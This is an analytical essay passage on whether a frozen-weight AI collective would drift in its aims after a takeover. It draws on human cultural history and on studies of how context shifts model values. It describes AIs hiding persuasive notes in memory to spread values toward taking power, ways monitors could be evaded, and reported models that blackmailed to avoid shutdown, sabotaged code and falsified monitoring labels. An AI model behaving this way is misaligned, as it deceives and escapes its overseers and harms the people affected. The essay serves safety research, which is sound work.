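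An adult's prior is also hard to call "inherited". People who enter an experiment on moral judgement already have decades of moral education, so a chain of such people might converge on what their shared upbringing taught them. Bowling (2017), in *The continuing legacy of nature versus nurture in biolinguistics*, objects more generally to theories that separate the contributions of biology and culture, because the two interact. For example, a child who grows up among feuding families may learn to see threats in behaviour that other children would ignore, so culture changes how the child interprets later evidence. The models can still show what effect a given prior would have, but not how much of that prior comes from genes.

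Researchers could test this directly by repeating the colour experiment with moral rules. They would start chains in several societies from very different rules, ask each participant to infer a rule from the previous person's judgements, and see where the chains ended. If chains in every society ended at the same rule, that would be evidence of a shared bias, but upbringing would be the better explanation if they ended at each society's norms.

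### What to measure in a fixed learner

These models apply whatever fixes the learner's bias, whether a genome or a set of weights. Researchers have already run iterated learning on language models. To predict what a group of such learners will come to value, they would need to estimate six quantities.

| Quantity | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Bias | Give learners equally strong evidence for two values and record which they adopt |
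| Noise | Compare the value that people or records express with the one that learners infer |
| Amount of evidence | Count the examples each learner sees and how many teachers they come from |
| Conformity | Vary the size of the majority and check whether learners favour it disproportionately |
| Selection | Record which teachers learners copy, and which learners go on to teach |
| Number of steps | Count how many times learners have passed the value on |

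An error in any one of these estimates could reverse the interpretation of a history. If children sample, have a prior of 0.6 and learn with 10% noise, the starting value would no longer have any effect after two thousand years, which is only about 80 human generations. With 0.1% noise, about 72% of its effect would remain, and a historian might mistake the persistence of an old custom for the influence of genes.

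## Where weights and memory resemble genes and culture, and where they do not

Human history is a good guide to an AI collective only if frozen weights work much like a genome and shared memory works much like a culture. Writers on AI drift disagree about how far this is true.

### Arguments that AI values would drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human culture is already drifting in a harmful direction. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that cultures now change faster from within, differ less from one another and face weaker selection than they did a few centuries ago. He worries about norms and status markers, not songs or technology. A person can take up a new song alone, but it is hard to hold a different norm from one's associates. Bad norms therefore disappear mainly when whole cultures fail, which now happens less often. Hanson suspects that falling birth rates are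 one result.

Hanson thinks human-like digital minds might face the same problem, since they too would get their norms from a culture, though stronger competition could spare them. If they inherited our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural reformers, their natural rate of drift would probably resemble ours, but they would change much faster per year because their economy might double every few months. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, also sees much less difference in pliability between human and AI desires than some people do, because culture makes people pliable too.

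However, Hanson is not writing about frozen weights. His digital minds include emulations of human brains, which would presumably keep learning as brains do. His argument supports loose bounds on a frozen model only if a mind that learns just by reading notes is about as pliable as a person.

Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, describes how values might spread through such notes. In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in its long-term memory, in a form people cannot read, to make later runs care more about AI welfare. This value might eventually become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company. Tests before release could miss the danger because testers cannot reproduce the long history of reading and writing notes that would produce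 it.

Mallen argues that some values may spread more than others because a run that wants lasting influence has a motive to pass its values on to later runs, while a run that only wants to finish its task does not. Even a small advantage could make a value widespread. Suppose that one note in 10,000 is written to persuade later copies to adopt a new aim, and that in each round of reading and writing, copies renew such notes 10% more often than other notes. After about 97 rounds, these notes would make up half the memory. If copies renewed them 10% less often, the notes would practically vanish. The weights largely determine which outcome occurs, because they determine how a copy reacts to what it reads. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example.

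### Whether context changes values or only judgements

The 2026 post *AI identity is not tied to its model* draws on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent, Pith, had moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to another company's model, Kimi K2.5, and described the change as "waking up in a different body". Another agent spent nearly all its time spreading hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. The post concludes that agents identify with their context more than with their weights, and that context determines a large part of their values. If so, a population of AIs would be more like a civilisation than a single being, and would find it harder to coordinate a sudden takeover.

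Pith's case would be remarkable if a set of values had really survived a change of weights, since no human culture has ever had to survive a change of species. But a model only imitating Pith from stored notes could have written the same description.

A commenter called the post's thesis almost completely false, arguing that models try to do what they think the user wants, so a model surrounded by talk of hadith will talk about hadith even if its values haven't changed. A better test is a context that calls for something the model's training opposes. The commenter had used another model, Hermes 4, to help build up a long racist conversation, and then asked Claude Opus to write the founding principles for a self-improving AI that would exterminate certain races. Claude refused, although agreeing would have been the most natural way to continue the conversation.

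This anecdote is evidence against the idea that a model adopts whatever identity its context implies. It is weaker evidence against drift, because a collective's aims could change a great deal without reaching genocide. The commenter also concedes that people can often lead a model into bad behaviour gradually, starting with merely inconsiderate acts, but thinks developers can patch this weakness. After a takeover there would be no developers to patch it, and small additions to memory could easily lead copies into bad behaviour in the same gradual way.

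The commenter later used invented numbers to explain how context could matter more in future. Suppose an AI's final aims consist of 2,000 yes-or-no choices, about 1,000 of which decide whether a superintelligence with those aims would spare humanity. Training on text settles perhaps 500 choices, and further training settles up to 1,000 more. Context settles the rest when the AI reflects hard on what it wants or starts improving itself. The choices left to context hardly affect an assistant's everyday work, but they matter once the AI is powerful enough for small differences in aims to lead to very different worlds. The commenter can therefore deny that context changes the values of today's models and still accept that it might shape what a ruling collective wants.

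The post's author replied that Claude would support any religion and fit into any culture, depending on its context, and that this is enough to bring copies into conflict. The commenter could describe the same behaviour as one fixed value, helpfulness, applied in different places. Which description is right might make little difference to the people affected.

New beliefs can also change conduct while values stay fixed. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives the example of an AI that values helping people and avoiding harm to them. It thinks about what "people" means, concludes that the word covers some animals or AIs, and stores the conclusion. Similarly, a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without first acquiring a new concern for suffering. If there were eight billion humans and a trillion running copies of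 an AI, and the collective came to count its copies as people, humans would be less than 1% of the people it wanted to help.

### The alignment drift hypothesis

In 2025 Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined a more general claim, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes to its weights or memory, even if developers keep only the changes that look aligned on fixed but unreliable tests.

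The argument is that alignment is a very particular arrangement, so random changes should tend to destroy it, much as random motion spreads the heat concentrated in a warm pot through a cold room. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers would correct any misalignment they noticed, so the system would have to drift into hidden misalignment, which is a particular arrangement too. The argument therefore works only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and they know of no test of that assumption.

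They think the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. For example, developers did not train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. In a small experiment, they trained two models further and gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting themselves. A Llama model hardly drifted. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which does not fit the hypothesis. Since this experiment changed the weights, it provides little evidence about models whose weights stay frozen.

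Their simulation is more useful here. It follows 10,000 agents that differ in how likely they are to drift at each step and how easily developers can detect the drift. Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted quickly and left the stable ones. A simplified calculation shows why the decline slows. If the agents' chances of drifting are spread evenly between 0 and 100% per step, those that have not drifted after 8 steps have an average chance of 10% at the next one. The average falls to 1% after 98 steps and 0.1% after 998.

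Identical copies would lose this protection. Suppose every agent has the same 0.1% chance of drifting at each step, and developers miss 2% of the cases and replace the rest with aligned agents. The misaligned share would be about 2% after 1,000 steps and 63% after 50,000. Selection cannot slow the drift if no agent is more stable than another. In a collective with frozen weights, stability could vary only if the copies used different memories, and it would improve only if something got rid of the unstable ones.

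### A genome or an adult brain

The largest difference between weights and a genome is that a finished model's weights already contain something like an upbringing, whereas people's genes do not contain their society's moral code.

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) compares evolution with learning during a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection changes the species only slightly in each generation. Even if just one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope was arguing against a different analogy, which predicts that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. But because rewards and prediction errors keep training a person throughout life, the account also implies that ancient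 and modern people are separate training runs of the same kind of learner, rather than one trained system in two settings.

A frozen model that reads a growing memory is one trained system in a changing setting. The closest machine equivalent to human history would be training the same untrained network separately on the writings of many different societies. Each run would produce different weights, and nobody would be surprised if the resulting models had different values. Human history is therefore mostly evidence about what a genome permits when people learn from birth, whereas a frozen collective has already done that learning.

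*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's history misleading, and singles out the claim that other animals lose everything they have learned when they die. Chimpanzee communities have their own customs, so that claim is at least too simple. But the comparison with AI depends only on how people learn, and people clearly go on learning.

Adults would be a better comparison than societies, but adults' brains also change with experience. Herd compares a model without memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but cannot learn anything new. A woman with this condition who kept a diary would wake every morning with the same character and read what she had written. Over the years, she might come to believe from the diary that a friend had betrayed her or that her country was now at war with a former ally, and she would act on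 that belief. But reading it could make her want to be cruel for its own sake only if something in her existing character responded to the suggestion.

This comparison suggests that frozen weights make drift less likely than a genome does, though perhaps not by much. A model learns from the writings of millions of people with incompatible moral codes, and before its developers shape its character, it will continue a text in almost any voice. According to the post on AI identity, later training still leaves a wide range of characters available. A model with frozen weights may therefore be able to play many roles, and experiments would have to establish whether its notes can turn one of them into a lasting aim.

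### Identical copies that begin again

Human children have to acquire their values, so a single generation that failed to teach a moral code could lose it. Copies of a frozen model would start each run with the character that training produced, even if the collective had erased its whole memory. This pull back toward the trained character has no close human equivalent, and it makes unlimited drift in the collective's aims less likely.

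Frozen weights do not guarantee that the collective will keep its original aims. In a chain where each learner learns from the previous one, the learners' bias acts in every generation, while the starting point acts only once. Weights likewise act in every run, so over the long term they pull the collective toward whatever they favour, which might not be what the copies wanted on the first day. For example, a model might have a slight tendency to agree with whatever it reads. At first it reads mostly human instructions and agrees with people. A few years after a takeover, it reads mostly its own notes and agrees with those, so its aims have changed even though the tendency has not. Herd allows that the values an AI finally settles on could depend heavily on the path it took, or could be predictable from its starting state.

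People differ in temperament, so a new doctrine may convince only one person in a hundred. Among identical copies of a model with the same memory, a note will probably convince either most of them or none, apart from the element of chance in how a model chooses its words. Small eccentric movements are therefore less likely to start, but a doctrine that did catch on would meet no stubborn minority. Human societies have often recovered abandoned values because dissenters kept them alive.

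### Records that do not fade

Much of human culture passes through memory and imitation, which introduce errors, whereas a computer can copy a text exactly any number of times. Copying errors are one cause of random drift, so exact copying should make an AI collective more stable. In year 100, a member could still read the collective's first notes word for word.

People can change how they interpret a text even when its wording stays the same. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that executing people for murders they committed at 16 or 17 did not violate the ban, and in 2005 it ruled the opposite. Between the two rulings, both the judges and society had changed. A frozen model is much more consistent than people are and, given the same text and surrounding material, will interpret the text in much the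 same way a century later.

But the surrounding material would not stay the same. A large memory will not fit into one context, so in each run the model must search it or rely on summaries, and what it finds affects how it interprets everything else. It will read a promise to "protect people" differently alongside records of a famine than alongside records of an armed revolt. Summaries also reintroduce the errors that exact copying prevents. Long-lived memory is therefore stabilising to the extent that copies consult original records rather than recent accounts of them.

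The ability to erase and revise records also allows systematic change. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, breaks cultural evolution down into producing variants, selecting the better ones and building on the results. A healthy scientific community removes refuted ideas from its textbooks, so the next generation learns from a better version. Byrnes thought the public models of the time could not really do this, because their discoveries lasted only within one context unless further training preserved them. A shared memory that copies can edit lets later copies build on earlier discoveries without that training. The collective could then improve its moral views as scientists improve theories, but it could also delete the objections to a bad idea, and later copies would never learn that anyone had raised them.

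### The pace of change

Five thousand years of recorded history span about 200 human generations. If each run of a model lasted an hour and read what the previous run had written, the collective would complete 200 runs in a little over eight days and nearly 9,000 in a year. If change were as likely per run as per human generation, it would therefore accumulate much faster in the collective than among people.

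Hanson doubts that years are the right measure of value change. If an AI society experiences a century's worth of events in a year, a century's worth of change in its values might seem no stranger to its members than ours does to us. Calendar time would still matter to people who had made an agreement with it, because a faster pace makes its values more likely to drift within a given period. The pace has much less effect on how far the values eventually drift if the weights pull the collective toward an attractor, since more steps would only bring it there sooner.

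### Values without a body

Ben Garfinkel, who has written on the long-term effects of AI, disagrees with Hanson about how similar people and AIs are. He thinks human biology gives people at least very strong biases toward certain values, and possibly hard constraints, and that AI systems need not share either. So people who worry that future agents might have very different and bad values have reason to worry about AI in particular.

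People also still feel cold and hungry in a culture that teaches that comfort is worthless, and on Pope's account these feelings keep training their brains. A doctrine that ignores them meets the same resistance in every new member. Nothing that happens to a frozen model trains it in this way, so a collective would lack one of the forces that keep human cultures near certain values, which makes drift somewhat more likely.

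The same difference also protects a frozen model from some kinds of change. Winning can change a gambler's brain so that he craves gambling, but a frozen model can't develop a new craving this way because success doesn't alter its weights. The weights may also contain stable tendencies, such as a trained reluctance to deceive, that resist a conflicting doctrine in every run, as hunger does in people.

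Garfinkel's point is strongest as a claim about AI systems in general. Two models with different training could differ far more than any two people, but that does not mean either model's values will change much from those it started with. A model that cared only about the number of stones in a pile would have stranger values than any human, yet those values might never change.

### Selection after a takeover

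Hanson expects digital minds to face much stronger selection than people do now. Companies could produce these minds faster than the economy grew, so their wages would fall to the minimum needed to keep them running. Poverty and war could then eliminate badly adapted cultures, as they did among people several centuries ago. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that market competition could end cultural drift, unless people protected AIs from that competition or legally required them to follow human culture.

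A collective that had taken over the world would have no such competition unless it chose to create some. By Hanson's own reasoning, it would be closer to humanity today, with weak selection and little variety. Garfinkel thinks random drift might become relatively more important if selection weakened greatly.

But the absence of rivals would remove one major cause of change. Competition favors values that help their holders win, whatever those holders valued at first. If two AI collectives were fighting for resources, one that devoted a tenth of its resources to human welfare might lose to one that devoted nothing. A collective without rivals could keep supporting human welfare indefinitely. Weak competition therefore makes a collective less likely to grow steadily more ruthless, but it also leaves the collective free to pick up wasteful or harmful aims.

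Changes in circumstances could alter an AI collective's values even if it had no rivals. Garfinkel estimates that without technological or economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. On this account, taking up farming changed some of people's values, rather than a new approval of hierarchy leading them to farm. Another participant in the discussion pointed to vegetarianism, which has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even where crops and climate are similar. Garfinkel accepted that such cultural differences can be important and long-lasting, but thinks technology matters more over very long periods. A collective in control of the world's industry would probably transform its own circumstances, which might change some of its aims.

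Selection could also continue inside the collective, among notes rather than societies. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in a passage that a reader posted beneath Hanson's article, compares today's AI to a domesticated animal. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduce, and people similarly decide which AI systems to develop and release. After a takeover, the copies would decide which notes to keep. They might choose carefully, as a breeder does, or just keep the notes that attract attention.

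*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses the term "slack" for how far an inner learning process can go before an outer process corrects it. Human culture has a lot of slack, but it is limited, because a society that stops having children must recruit outsiders or disappear. A collective with frozen weights and no rivals would face almost no outside correction except physical failure. A change in its aims that left its power stations running could last indefinitely, unless the copies themselves objected.

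The collective would also have a single shared environment. Human societies spread over deserts, islands and forests, so a practice that died out in one place could survive in another and later return. A practice lost from a single shared memory would have nowhere else to survive. But copies that face the same conditions also have fewer reasons to adopt different values. Expansion to other stars would change this, because messages would take years to arrive and the one memory would in effect become many.

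| Feature | Human societies | Collective with frozen weights | Effect on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | A genome with no particular moral code | Weights with a trained character | Less likely |
| Differences between members | People vary in genes and upbringing | Copies are identical | Fewer small changes, but less resistance to large ones |
| Starting point of each new member | A child must learn its values | Each run begins with the trained character | Unlimited drift less likely, though a move to an attractor remains possible |
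| Records | People misremember, and readers change | Exact copies and a consistent reader, but also searches, summaries and deletions | Less likely if copies consult the originals |
| Pace | About 200 generations in 5,000 years | Possibly thousands of steps a year | More likely within a given number of years |
| Bodily reward | Hunger, pain and affection act throughout life | None | Somewhat more likely |
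| Competition | Rival societies and natural selection | Little, except among notes | Random drift more likely, a slide toward ruthlessness less likely |
| Environment | Many, partly separate | One | Fewer reasons to diverge, but no outside reserve of lost values |

The first row matters most because it affects whether human history is relevant evidence at all. If weights are more like an adult's brain than a genome, the variety of human societies is weak evidence of how far a frozen model's aims could shift. The other differences mostly affect how quickly those aims would shift and whether anything would stop the change.

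### Whether a collective could preserve its aims

A collective could also preserve its aims deliberately. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve complex goals for millions of years or longer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one method, in which the founders of an institution would give an AI the goal of enforcing the institution's constitution, store copies of the AI's weights in several places, and reload the original to check later systems.

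Keeping the weights intact would be easy. Suppose the collective stores three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of corrupting any given digit, and a program resets every digit once a year to the value that at least two copies share. The chance of the program setting a given digit to the wrong value would be about three in a trillion per year. More copies or more frequent repairs would reduce it further.

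The memory is harder to protect because the collective needs it to change. A language model's aims depend on the same weights as its knowledge, so the collective can't lock the aims in a separate file and let everything else develop. A new factual belief, such as one about who counts as a person, can also change what those aims lead the model to do.

Because the weights are frozen, a fresh copy with no memory is the same as the original, which makes it a convenient judge. The collective could show it recent decisions and ask whether it approves. Mallen proposes something similar for developers, a monitoring copy without access to the long-term memory, but points out that it may lack the context to recognise a bad action. For example, if a fresh copy saw the collective emptying a city, it would have to read the records to find out whether this was oppression or an evacuation before a flood,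 and the agents it is supposed to judge wrote those records. Reading more of them would help it understand the decision but would also expose it further to whatever changed the others.

Mallen also suggests keeping several independent memories. If nine still supported an early promise and the tenth did not, the difference would be a clear warning. This method would catch random drift, which moves separate memories in different directions. It would miss a change that the weights make likely, because all ten memories would move the same way.

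A collective that compared its aims only with last month's might approve many small changes that add up to one it would have rejected at the start. Comparing its aims each month with the original ones would catch this, provided the collective still judged the total change by its original standards.

Mallen warns that an AI that reads a misaligned note and endorses it may choose not to report it. Similarly, most people today regard the abolition of slavery as progress and would not let a revived slave-owning legislature veto their laws. Copies whose values had drifted could also regard the original as naive and treat its objections as proof of how much they had learned.

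A collective that wanted to prevent this would have to act before it drifted. It could give fresh copies control over something the others needed, such as electricity, and require the copies' consent to any change in the arrangement. The copies would forget everything after each decision, so they could not accumulate new values. But they would depend on others for information, and agents trying to get around them would have years to learn which descriptions of a plan won their approval.

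The collective might also want to change its values. Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI that sometimes thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. Such revision could be as hard for anyone else to predict as drift, which is change that nobody set as a goal. Herd suggests that this kind of reflection could give an AI more coherent and stable values, which might be better or worse than its original ones.

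### When the weights stop being frozen

A ruling collective could also choose to train new weights, and the argument about frozen weights would then no longer apply. It would have good reasons to do so. The knowledge in its old weights would become more and more outdated, and making up for that by rereading notes takes time and computation. A new design might also be far more capable.

The main reason for an AI collective to keep its weights frozen would be the risk of creating a successor with different aims. One reader of *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* observed that if alignment is very hard, the first superhuman AI should hesitate to build a better version of itself, because it could not be sure the new version would share its goals. Hesitating would be riskier if the collective had rivals, since a less cautious competitor could improve faster. After a successful takeover, it would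 have no rivals and could wait without falling behind, so frozen weights might last longest then.

If it did retrain, its tests for misalignment could become less reliable. Clymer and colleagues built a toy model of training with four adjustable numbers, including how aligned the system was and how much a misalignment detector overestimated that alignment. Whenever the detector found a problem, training made the system more aligned but also made the detector slightly worse, and hidden misalignment accumulated over time. When they added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. Such a penalty might exist in practice if the detector relied on the same internal representations as the system's useful abilities, because distorting the detector would then also make the system less capable.

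## How far context moves one model with fixed weights

A collective with frozen weights can change its aims only if text in its shared memory changes what individual copies pursue. So it matters how much such text can change a model's behavior, and whether it changes the model's aims or only its answers.

### How a model learns from its context

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. If someone types "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word, although nobody trained it to complete lists of this kind.

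Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave an early account of how this could work. To predict the next word of a document, a model must work out what kind of document it is reading. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this hidden pattern a concept. Given a prompt, the model in effect estimates how likely each concept is and combines their predictions:

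P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The last term is a posterior, like the one the village children calculated after watching an adult respond to an insult. As the prompt includes more examples, one concept gets nearly all the probability, and in this sense the prompt "selects" it. Xie and colleagues proved this for an idealised model that fits its training text perfectly. They also trained small networks on artificial text built from such concepts, and the networks learned from examples in their context.

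To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model reading a shared notebook starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that it should write as someone who breaks promises whenever that benefits them. Each note is independent evidence, and a promise-breaker would be three times as likely as a promise-keeper to write it. After six notes the probability is 42%, and after ten it is 98%. If further training cut the starting probability to one in a million, the number of notes needed to pass 50% would rise only from seven to 13. If the starting probability were zero, no number of notes would raise it.

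The proof assumes that the model has already learned the prompt's concept. On this account, context can supply new facts but can only select among patterns the weights already hold. This limits how far context can move the model, but the limit may still allow a wide range of values, since the training text contains many moral codes. The theory does not explain why larger networks learned better from context even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, and it leaves out the later training that shapes an assistant's conduct.

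### What a model can express and what it tends to do

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, applied a similar idea to values. They argued that a language model is more like a collection of perspectives than a person with one set of values, and that each context brings out one of those perspectives.

Kovač and colleagues gave psychologists' questionnaires about values to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in contexts that had nothing to do with values. In one experiment, the model first read the opening of a Wikipedia article on jazz, gospel or another kind of music. In others, it first chatted about chess or grammar, or saw the question laid out as computer code. The chat topic and the layout each significantly affected the scores for all ten personal values, and the music articles affected nine. For example,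 the model scored lower on benevolence when the question appeared as C++ code than when it appeared in a chat. The researchers report that the shifts were often much larger than those people show over eight years of early adulthood.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told 16 models which values to express, for example by asking a model to answer as someone who cares enormously about power. They scored each model from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum) by how far the requested values rose above the others. GPT-3.5 reached 0.68, while some older models stayed near zero. The most responsive models included those trained with human feedback, so training a model to be helpful may also make it better at adopting values on request.

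The first experiment is closer to measuring what the model tends to do, because nobody asked it to change. The second measures what a model can be made to express, and a high score is no more alarming than an actor's ability to play a murderer. Drift depends mainly on the model's tendencies, although instructions stored in its memory could also lead it to express things it normally wouldn't.

Cultural hints had much less effect on a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Some requests began by naming one of 12 countries as the writer's home. The model adjusted its tone a little, but the shift in the values behind its advice was indistinguishable from zero for every country. Pourdavood also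 put the survey questions to the model directly, five times each. Of the 47 questions to which it gave a usable answer more than once, it answered 40 the same way every time.

The sentence about a country is a weak test because it gives the model no reason to change its mind, though GPT-3.5 shifted when given an article about jazz, which offers no reason either. Better training or different methods may explain the contrast. Kovač and colleagues looked for small differences in questionnaire scores, while Pourdavood had Claude itself judge which value each piece of advice implied. A human who checked 40 of those judgements agreed closely with them.

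Values shift with context in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values, it found that Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of its quality. But warmth and rigour are closer to manners than to final aims. A doctor can be gentler with one patient than with another while wanting both to recover.

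### Before and after a debate

The most direct measurements come from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again. The weights stayed the same, so any systematic change came from the added text.

One of the four tasks was a debate, in which two models took opposite sides and each tried to convince the other. In the persuasion task, which ran for ten rounds, only one model tried to convince the other, using a set technique such as giving facts or encouraging empathy. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In the research task, it searched the web for material on such a figure and took notes.

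Geng and colleagues measured actions as well as statements. For instance, to test a model's view of veganism, they could ask for its opinion or see whether it picked a vegan restaurant. In the action tests, the model chose among software tools or described what it would do, and another model judged which side the choice favoured. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated belief changed, and then the percentage in which the action changed. The persuasion figures are for persuasion by giving facts.

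| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
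| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed only about a quarter, partly because it refused to discuss requests it considered unsafe. But the two models' actions changed almost equally often. Stated beliefs tended to change in the early rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Testing only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss much of the effect of a long conversation history.

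Geng and colleagues chose debate questions that divide models, so their figures don't show that half of GPT-5's values are open to change. The safety questions were requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, and the moral dilemmas came from principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, on which models often disagree. A model is probably easier to move on such questions than on whether torture for fun is wrong. The percentages also include any answers that a model would have changed if asked twice without a debate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since.

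Shifts after reading and research were mostly smaller, but this may be partly because these tasks used political questions. Reading moved models toward the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move the other way.

Specific arguments do not seem to explain these shifts. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 of them, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. When Grok 4 read conservative texts, it changed its answer in 90% of cases with the full text and in 83% to 90% with sentences missing. The test covered only ten questions and six texts. The result fits the idea that context selects a perspective, since a model weighing arguments should have moved less without them. If the same is true of a shared memory,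 deleting the notes that argue for a bad aim might not be enough, because the tone of the remaining notes could have the same effect.

### Repetitive work and political attitudes

Experience can also change a model's answers when nobody is arguing for anything. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports a 2026 experiment in which each AI agent played "Worker C" in a team of four and summarised a technical document. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

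- **Work:** a manager either accepted the summary quickly or sent it back five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
- **Pay:** the four workers received equal credits, or unequal credits based on performance, on a coin flip or on a rule that favoured a system run by a human.
- **Manner:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** half of the agents learned that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

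Each agent then rated political statements from 1 to 7. Agents that had repeatedly redone their work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, and the largest change was a rise in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Among the Claude agents, support for redistribution and labour unions also rose. Pay, manner and threats made no large difference.

The shifts were small, at about 2% to 5% of the scale. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* nevertheless calls the effect on Claude medium to large, because it reached 0.6 standard deviations. Both descriptions can be right, since copies of one model answer so much alike that even a small shift is large compared with the variation among their answers. If Claude's average moved by 0.3 points, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations implies that its answers typically varied by only half a point. Such a small shift would hardly alter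 what the copies do.

A follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether agents could pass the shift on through memory. Agents wrote a short note for a future copy of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the job. On average, agents that read notes from the repetitive job still expressed more radical views than those that read notes from the easy one. The notes rarely mentioned politics, so an operator who searched them for political content would have found little to remove. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

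A copy's experience changed a later copy's answers through text alone, which is close to the process that the argument about frozen weights requires. But the notes passed only once, and the agents wrote them at the researchers' request. The researchers measured survey answers and short pieces of writing rather than conduct, and some of the writing showed that the agents knew they were in a study. Experiments on groups of agents with memory could test whether such shifts grow or fade over many exchanges.

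### How well training holds in new situations

Developers train models to keep certain values in every context. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why this sometimes fails. In earlier tests, some Claude 4 models acting as agents in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers mainly attribute the misbehavior to the models' safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. They cite as evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea of selection, in which the same weights could produce either a well-behaved assistant or a fictional schemer, and the context helped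 determine which one appeared.

Training on thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, with examples of the AI behaving well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method used conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. It matched the best results of training on the test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader set of tests.

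Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also improved behavior in situations the documents never described. In one experiment, training on these documents and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents survived later training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) likewise reports that the best fixes for ten common failures, such as deception and flattery, still worked on new tests, in longer conversations and on larger models.

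Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that carried over widely, but also that training on close copies of a test could improve the score on that test without improving behaviour elsewhere. They acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not try. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs.

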